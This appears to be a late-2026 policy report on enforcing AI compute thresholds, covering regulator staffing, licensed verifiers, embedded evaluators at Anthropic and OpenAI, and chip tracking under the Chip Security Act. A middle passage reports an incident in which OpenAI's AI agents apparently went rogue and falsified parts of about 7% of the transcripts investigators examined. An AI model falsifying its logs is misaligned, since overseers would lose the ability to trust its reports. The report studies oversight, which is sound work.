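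The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tests models but cannot compel companies to act. Congress gave its predecessor $10 million for fiscal year 2024, enough to buy about 330 AI chips at $30,000 each. Jake Taylor, a physicist who now runs an AI company, helped establish the centre. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) recalls a small and excellent team with "neither the funding nor the access" to work inside the frontier companies, and says the gap has not closed since. He wants Congress to fund such teams.

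California splits the work between two bodies with many other duties. The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly coordinates disaster response, receives reports of AI incidents and companies' summaries of internal risks. The attorney general brings the lawsuits. Neither has a standing team of compute auditors under SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, argues that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

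In New York, a research centre at SUNY Binghamton will evaluate advanced models and help the state's new office, DIGIT, review companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It is still unclear whether DIGIT itself will hire enough people, and a spokesperson declined to give details of how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

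The companies are much bigger than these offices and pay far more. The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development had 533 signatories from Anthropic alone, nearly four times the staff the Commission planned for its whole AI Office. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year, about a tenth of the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI.

A regulator doesn't need to match a company's headcount, because auditors check samples and don't have to build anything. Placing ten auditors at each of six companies, at $400,000 a year per person including overheads, would cost a government $24 million a year, the price of 800 chips. The harder problem is persuading 60 qualified people to work for a government, or finding a body outside the civil service that can employ them at a competitive salary.

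### What each route asks of a regulator

An auditor reading job logs needs to recognise that ten jobs with different names may be one training run that kept restarting. From the training code, the auditor can learn how many parameters the model has, which number format the chips used, and whether the run adds to an earlier model's compute total. Only some audit work takes the skills of a frontier researcher. Matching serial numbers to purchase records is closer to ordinary accounting, and an experienced data-centre engineer can judge whether a claimed amount of idle capacity is plausible.

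Even experts can find the records difficult to review. After the Hugging Face incident, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

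The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The transcripts recorded behaviour rather than chip-hours, but a compute auditor could face the same problem, since AI agents now launch many research jobs. A log may contain false entries that no employee made and no company leader knows about. Comparing logs with something the agents can't alter, such as power draw, is therefore more valuable.

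Hardware mechanisms call for different people, and they need some of them earlier.

| | Audits | Hardware mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule starts | Agree on log formats and on how to convert different chips | Attack prototypes, then approve the design and its firmware |
| Routine work | Read logs and code, and match chips to the inventory | Protect signing keys, renew licences and approve firmware updates |
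| When something looks wrong | Trace the job and interview its owner | Decide whether tampering, a fault or a classifier error caused the alarm |
| When equipment breaks | Ask for the missing records | Replace the device and check that nobody broke it on purpose |

Broken equipment would be a constant burden for regulators. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them from faults in the chips or their memory. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 interruptions a day. If each chip sat in a sealed enclosure, somebody would have to witness or approve many repairs. A regulator that did this badly would either halt lawful work or approve so many repairs without checking them that the seals would mean little.

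#### Who certifies the chips

A hardware system would reduce the routine work, because experts could examine a design once and then rely on it at every company that used it. There are few chip families, so ten good security engineers might manage to examine them all, but they would struggle to audit six companies continuously. A hardware system would therefore help a government that can hire only a few experts.

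The government could also delegate much of the testing to private laboratories. Taylor's precedent for testing AI models is the programme NIST has run since 1995 to validate cryptographic modules, the devices and software that encrypt data for federal agencies. Laboratories paid by the manufacturer test each module against a public standard, FIPS 140, and government staff review the results. The programme is an even better precedent for testing chips, because their security functions resemble the products it already covers.

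Certification can also miss serious faults. In 2017, Czech researchers found that security chips made by the German company Infineon had produced weak encryption keys for years, although some products containing them had passed FIPS 140 validation. The fault affected roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The laboratories that tested the products were specialists working with a mature technology, and an AI chip with a guarantee processor would be newer and more complicated.

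Hardware mechanisms shift much of the required skill to chip makers and test laboratories, but the regulator must still be able to judge whether they have done their work properly. It would also need investigators to follow up alarms, and auditors to enforce any rule about what the compute was used for. Weak regulators have some reason to prefer a simple meter to a programmable system with licences and classifiers, because a meter would be easier to have tested and would lead to fewer disputes. However, a government that cannot recruit even a few auditors will probably have the same trouble recruiting chip-security engineers.

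### Licensing private verifiers

California has chosen to certify private bodies to do the checking. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing risk. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may do audits needed for compliance with state law (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

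SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers. The agency must consider whether a verifier has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the company it assesses. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing verifiers that account for problems such as misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

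The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, lets a verifier be paid by the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The company can still choose its verifier and hire a more lenient one next time, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat audit experiment removed that incentive.

Verifiers must also report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require them to submit their findings about particular companies. They may redact trade secrets and security information from the annual reports if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

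Developers don't have to use a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, which promoted the bill, described it as a voluntary framework. An earlier version would have created a state AI standards and safety commission, which could have built up expertise within the government. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August, along with provisions for the state to write minimum standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed both changes but still considered a state system of verifiers premature. OpenAI supported both final bills.

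Developers still have some reason to hire a verifier, because a court may consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Demand may also come from the yearly audits that Illinois requires from 1 January 2028. California's criteria are due the same day, so the first Illinois audits will probably begin before any verifier has a long record under the Californian scheme.

### Evaluators inside the companies

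Outside evaluators already work inside the two companies that disclosed the summer's best-known incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their publications but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

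A month later OpenAI announced a pilot with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

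| | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within agreed limits | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

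Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for compute and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to describe its working conditions as essential. These rights are useful because they at least let readers tell how much the evaluators saw.

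The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for compute rules, because models that a company never releases are the most likely to escape notice. The OpenAI Foundation committee would learn about them, but no public authority would. A legislature could fix this by giving the regulator a right to the unredacted report, which would not require the company to reveal secrets to competitors.

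#### Conclusions without the evidence

In METR's first major report under its closer access to Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could help other developers, according to the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the subject that New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would regulate.

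METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and to state whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know what is missing, but have to trust METR's reasoning where it relies on evidence they can't see.

Even with access, researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. They could read internal material that no meter would record and still found it hard to measure the speed-up. A regulator with less skill and only a chip's count of total operations would know far less about how automated the research had become.

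None of these projects is a compute audit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise in testing what models can do and in how those tests go wrong. But it also gives compute as an example of information too sensitive to publish, and offers this sensitivity as a reason to let evaluators see inside the company. Evaluators with that access could probably check a compute report if they had a mandate to do so and brought in a few data-centre engineers.

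### Who pays for an investigation

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 for every transcript in the data. CAISI's predecessor could have paid for that much model use in 25 such investigations only by spending its entire 2024 budget, including the money for salaries.

In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the investigators themselves warned that relying on the credits could weaken the inquiry. The model they used was another possible weakness because, as Stan points out, it came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If it tended to overlook certain behaviour in related models, the investigators might not have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by checking a sample by hand or running the same analysis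 on another company's model, though the second option would have meant showing OpenAI's transcripts to an outside system.

METR can probably afford to buy its own computing in future. In August 2026 it announced it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than the entire funding for New York's new centre. It also disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year, including the theft of a key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR is an attractive target because it holds several frontier companies' secrets, so it has to spend part of its budget protecting them.

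METR would depend on companies' goodwill even with more money. OpenAI set the dates and questions that the inquiry could cover, and its limits excluded earlier incidents during training and the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators again. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its findings.

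OpenAI was fairly generous in practice. It invited the investigators back twice, once to answer questions about the data and once to supply more transcripts, after they pointed out gaps. METR also reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The arrangement worked because the company had already admitted the incident and wanted a credible account of it. A company hiding a training run would have no such reason to help, so investigators would need a legal right to enter.

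Several proposals would make assessors less dependent on developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's tests of models' hacking abilities. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers for funding because their contracts restrict outside work. They could presumably also lend engineers for compute audits, although an extra assessor would slow decisions.

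Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a standards body funded by the frontier companies, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. It would test models that companies volunteered, up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being tested. Industry funding alone seems less of a problem, since a compulsory levy can pay for independent auditors. Voluntary testing is a bigger problem for compute rules, because a company would never volunteer a model it was hiding.

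### Trusting companies and then verifying

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, defends California's approach of trusting companies first and checking their evidence afterwards, because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The approach is partly a way to learn, since a legislature may act too late if it waits for certainty or entrench a bad rule if it acts at once. The report also concedes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

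The obvious objection to this arrangement is that the government is trusting companies well before it can verify what they say. A regulator that depends on a company to explain the company's systems may accept a bad explanation because nobody on its staff can see the flaw. It may also hesitate to offend the only people who can explain the next problem.

The careers of the report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. One author has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served as an adviser, has moved to OpenAI. Another author now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state is recruiting from the same pool. They finished the report before moving, and the moves don't show that their work was biased. But when a government relies on a few dozen specialists, the person who knows a company best will often be someone who has worked there or hopes to.

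Defenders of legal powers reply that governments have investigated complicated businesses before without permanently employing all the experts they needed. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, for example, a court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why. He had subpoena power and hired a firm of financial specialists, and his team interviewed more than 250 people.

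His report of March 2010 revealed that Lehman had temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet by recording short-term loans as sales. The transactions were real but misleadingly labeled, much like training runs that a company records as serving customers. Officials from two financial regulators had worked inside the bank for months before it failed, but Lehman had not told the government about the practice. The investigators found it because they could demand the internal records and had specialists who understood them. According to Valukas, the auditor Lehman paid had known about the practice and failed to challenge the bank's disclosures.

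This is encouraging for audits of past compute use, but rather discouraging for evaluators who see only what a company chooses to show them. The inquiry also took over a year, cost tens of millions of dollars, and came after the collapse, when Lehman's former managers no longer controlled the files. An AI regulator would face an operating company with good lawyers, and would first need some reason to suspect it.

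A regulator could shorten the delay by signing contracts with specialists in advance, agreeing on security rules with the companies, and practising on reports that nobody disputes. A standing team would then know how each company keeps its logs before having to challenge them. To enforce a rule meant to stop runs in progress, the regulator would also need the power to suspend work before the experts had finished their review.

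## What is gained and risked by sharing one hardware system

Most of the political pressure to put monitoring features into AI chips comes from concerns other than domestic regulation. Congress wants to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China, and some researchers want countries to be able to verify compliance with an AI treaty. If chip makers build features for these purposes, a domestic regulator could use them too, which would cost much less than requiring a separate chip for domestic regulation.

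A feature built for another purpose often cannot provide the information needed for domestic compute thresholds, but the argument assumes that it can.

### Where a chip is and what it has done

An export regulator mainly wants to know whether a chip is still where the exporter said it would be. One way to check is to time a message between the chip and a trusted server. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with its own key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometres of cable away. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

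Such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in. The checks also can't show who is using the chip.

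A domestic threshold depends on how much compute was used to train each model, which a regulator can't determine from the chips' location. Suppose a regulator knows that 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 were in one building in Texas all last year. At 40% of peak speed, they could have trained anywhere from zero to 12 models with 10^26 FLOP each. The regulator probably knew the address already, and could have sent an inspector there.

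Location records could still help auditors find compute that a company left out of its account, especially in data centres abroad. But the chip maker's sales ledger and the serial numbers in the racks provide much of the same information, and neither requires a new feature.

A treaty needs evidence that a rival government will accept. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security features to fall short. Manufacturers usually design these features with weaker attackers in mind, rush them to market, and build them so tightly into their own products that others cannot easily copy them. A rival may also suspect that the features contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

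They suggest that states could design the critical parts together from scratch, or that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every device. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they tested one in every 1,000 finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

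Little of this is necessary at home, where the developer usually doesn't make its own chips and is within the regulator's legal reach.

| | Export control | Treaty between rivals | Domestic compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Where is the chip, and who has it? | Has the other side kept to the agreed limits? | How much compute did each developer use to train each model? |
| Who must believe the answer | The exporting government | Governments that distrust each other | A regulator and, in a dispute, a court |
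| Likely opponent | Smugglers and front companies | A state with specialised laboratories | A company, or a team inside it |
| Most useful feature | Location check or inventory | Security processor and enclosure that both sides trust | Signed count of operations, linked to a model |

All three uses could share some parts, such as firmware that outsiders can check and a secret key that identifies the chip. It would be harder to share the difficult parts, which are a count of a model's computation across thousands of chips and an enclosure that can withstand attack by a state.

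### What each benefit depends on

Once a chip has a protected key and a counter that signs its readings, producing a domestic compute report is mostly a software task. Aarne and Petrie use 5% of a chip's cost as an illustrative figure for the cost of its security features. For a million chips at $30,000 each, that is $1.5 billion, which would fund a staff of 60 auditors, at a total of $24 million a year, for more than six decades. A government would therefore be unlikely to buy such a system for domestic audits alone, but it might use one already paid for under a treaty or an export law.

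Domestic use would be cheap only if the hardware funded for the other purpose included a counter as well as a location check. Chip makers would also have to include the feature in chips they sell at home. They might do so to avoid maintaining separate designs, but their commercial incentive comes from exports. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if regulators could monitor chips reliably, they might allow sales to more countries, so manufacturers would gain customers by cooperating. Including a counter for domestic regulation would not bring them new customers.

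Companies might also have to disclose fewer trade secrets than in an audit, because a chip's certificate need not reveal how they trained a model. This benefit depends on the certificate being enough to show whether a company complied. It could be enough for a reporting threshold, but under a cap on automated research an auditor would still have to read the code to find out what the work was for.

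The extra privacy comes from the design of the meter, so a purely domestic system could offer it too. Sharing might even reduce privacy. If a system sends chip locations to one agency, training totals to another and details of how chips are connected to a third, more officials can piece together how a developer builds its models. O'Gara and colleagues accept that there must be rules about what outsiders may learn from the hardware and how they may act on it.

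A shared system could also let regulators learn at home how often meters fail, how long repairs take and how many alarms are false, before the stability of a treaty depends on the answers. A faulty reading in Texas leads to a visit from an engineer, but in a rival state it could cause a diplomatic crisis.

The domestic system would have to resemble the treaty's for this to be of much use. Aarne and Petrie think existing firmware and processor designs could carry over fairly well, because experts can verify them afterwards. Physical defences are harder to verify and may need a new joint design. Years of domestic use without a known breach would also be weak evidence that a design could withstand an attack by a state, since few companies would have attacked it with a state's resources. A rival might trust the design less if the other side had spent those years studying its weaknesses.

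The case for starting early is stronger, because long lead times mean a legislature might need to order hardware years before it knows which rules it wants to enforce. To be useful as insurance, though, a hardware feature has to be fairly general. A signed operation counter could support a threshold, a pause or perhaps a treaty, while a location check would be little help with any of them. Installing a feature early also creates a security risk, because attackers can use it even if the government has never switched it on.

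### One weakness in many chips

Nvidia set out its objections to built-in controls in August 2025. According to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025), the Chinese government had accused the company of hiding backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied, and Congress was considering the Chip Security Act.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that a feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's reasoning is that good security uses several layers so that no single flaw can bring a system down, while a kill switch deliberately creates such a flaw and the owner cannot remove it. Nvidia adds that a kill switch would damage trust in American technology, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

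Its historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which was meant to give Americans strong encryption while the government kept access to the keys. Researchers soon found flaws. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption.

Dean Ball also objects to hardware controls because they could weaken security and enable surveillance. These risks are related, because an intruder may be able to use the same channel that lets a regulator collect information about a chip or send it commands. Intruders similarly exploited Vodafone's Greek phone network in 2004 and 2005, using wiretapping functions built into its exchanges to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

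Nvidia's objection is strongest against chips that can refuse to work. A thief who steals the key of a simple meter can forge that meter's readings but cannot stop the chip. A thief with the manufacturer's master key could forge readings from every chip, which would make the readings useless as evidence but leave the data centres running. An attacker with the regulator's licensing key, however, might authorise forbidden work, and could prevent lawful users from renewing their licences by deleting the key. If failed renewals stopped a million chips for a day, the lost computing alone would cost $48 million at $2 per chip-hour, twice the yearly cost of those 60 auditors.

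Nvidia distinguishes hardware controls from monitoring and diagnostic software, which it supports as long as users know about it and consent. A compulsory meter would fall between the two, since the metered company would know about it but could not lawfully turn it off.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even a location check could make chips less secure. Software that answers outside requests gives attackers another target, and if many chips run the same software, one flaw affects all of them. This gives a domestic regulator a reason to prefer off-chip sensors where they would be sufficient. Someone who hacked an electrical current sensor could falsify its readings but could not use it to control the chip.

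#### Limited reports and divided keys

The designers of these mechanisms accept many of these risks and propose three main safeguards.

One safeguard is to limit what the chip reports. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, says that timed location checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. This is fairly convincing for a signal that gives only a chip's rough position, but less so for a programmable system that could report much more after an update. O'Gara and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed mechanisms could help governments spy on citizens and suppress lawful activities. Limiting reports therefore protects companies and their customers only if the government cannot easily change the limits.

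Open designs address the fear of hidden weaknesses by letting outside experts check for backdoors. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, and Caliptra, a security component for data-centre chips that Nvidia helped to develop. But they concede that a subtle flaw can survive inspection, so the designers would also have to justify each choice. Publishing a design also does not prove that the factory followed it.

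To guard against abuse of power, they propose dividing control. In their international system, several approvers would have to consent to changes to the rules on the chips, and a baseline set of rules would apply if the approvers could not agree. In a domestic version, the regulator, a court and the chip maker might each hold a key. Suppose each has a 1% chance of having its key stolen in a given year. If shutting down chips requires any two keys and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves could order a shutdown falls to about 0.03%.

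Divided control works less well for licences that expire. If two key holders must approve each renewal, a dispute or a missed deadline could stop lawful work, unless the chips fell back on a baseline that let the work continue. Key holders are also less independent of each other within one country than between rival states. The same government may direct the regulator and be able to pressure the chip maker, so the safeguard would depend heavily on the court.

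#### Lawful users and new purposes

A hardware mandate can affect many organisations that will never train a frontier model. If security features add 5% to the price, a university that buys 100 chips at $30,000 each pays an extra $150,000. An audit of six large developers would cost the university nothing. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips in 2023, according to figures cited by O'Gara and colleagues, so a mandate could at least exclude ordinary computers and phones.

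Export rules already burden honest buyers. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, a sales executive at a server company says that new American rules on remote access have added another layer of compliance for properly vetted customers in Malaysia. He would happily install tracking software if it helped his customers get approval. A technical check might save them time if it replaced some of the paperwork.

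Governments and companies may also find new uses for a feature after it is in place. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers could use hardware mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for instance by stopping customers from training AI on cheaper gaming chips. That would help a manufacturer charge different customers different prices, a commercial goal unrelated to safety.

Road charging shows that the law can affect whether a system built for one purpose is used for another. London installed cameras to collect its congestion charge, and in 2007 the British government gave the police live access to them for counterterrorism. Germany's law on lorry tolls, by contrast, bars the authorities from using toll data for other purposes, even in criminal investigations. A law on AI chips could contain a similar ban, though a later legislature could repeal it more easily than anyone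 could remove the feature from the chips.

### The Chip Security Act in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the most advanced American proposal of this kind. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that would require the Department of Commerce to establish security mechanisms for advanced chips exported from the United States (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

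On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the yearly defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach the Act and two related bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act had not become law as of 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

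The Act might not put anything new into chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says that the required mechanisms could include on-site audits and legal attestations as well as location trackers. It estimates that the Department of Commerce's export-control bureau would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

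*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an early draft by the bill's House sponsor, provided that the law did not oblige the government to require kill switches or hardware-based location checks, though it did not forbid them. The draft also directed the Department of Commerce to study stronger measures within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and then to require any improvements it identified. The mechanisms could therefore have expanded without a new vote in Congress.

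The dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible is partly political. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

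Nvidia has since moved towards tracking on its own. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as in one large training cluster. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

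The software also has technical limits. According to Voltgrid News, the software's signed statements work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and a well-resourced opponent could fake a chip's location. Nvidia has disclosed no kill switch in Fleet Intelligence, so the new policy does not contradict the company's 2025 post. But Nvidia described acceptable monitoring then as optional and under the user's control, and it is now making some monitoring a condition of doing business.

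Neither the Act nor Nvidia's policy requires tracking of chips that an American company uses in the United States. The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. In the debate that December, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, spoke of tagging "any chip that leaves the United States". New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 covers domestic compute, but it relies on company reports and licensed examiners.

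However, the Congressional Budget Office says the Act would require companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips to give the Department of Commerce information on request, even if they need no export licence. This ordinary legal power reaches further into the domestic market than any other part of the bill.

### Capability without a mandate

Building hardware mechanisms for export controls now would give domestic regulators only some of the parts they need for a working system. Location software gives them chips that can identify themselves, a way to send signed messages, and practice in handling both, but it doesn't count the operations that went into each model.

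The large developers that domestic thresholds cover may also be among the last to receive new hardware features under an export law. Huizenga's draft would have accepted regular certificates from companies headquartered in the United States that could show they kept secure control of their chips. An American developer with a data centre abroad might therefore have complied by submitting certificates, while a less trusted foreign operator would have had to install tracking software.

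Still, records that a developer keeps for its own use could help regulators. According to Martin, Fleet Intelligence also helps companies monitor the health of their chips and view all of them in one place, so an American developer might install it for convenience. A state attorney general with grounds for an investigation could then subpoena the inventory and compare it with the list the developer gave its auditor. This would help domestic enforcement without a new chip mandate, but the regulator could not count on it, because a developer with something to hide could choose not to use the software.

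A legislature that wants to keep the hardware option open could require the next generation of AI chips to include a counter that signs its readings, which would be more useful than a location requirement. The same law would forbid the government to collect those readings until a further law allows it. This would save some of the years that hardware takes to spread and leave the decision about surveillance to a later vote. It would not resolve Nvidia's concern about security, since the counter could ship with a flaw. The requirement would be easier to defend, though, if the counter could report but not stop the chip.
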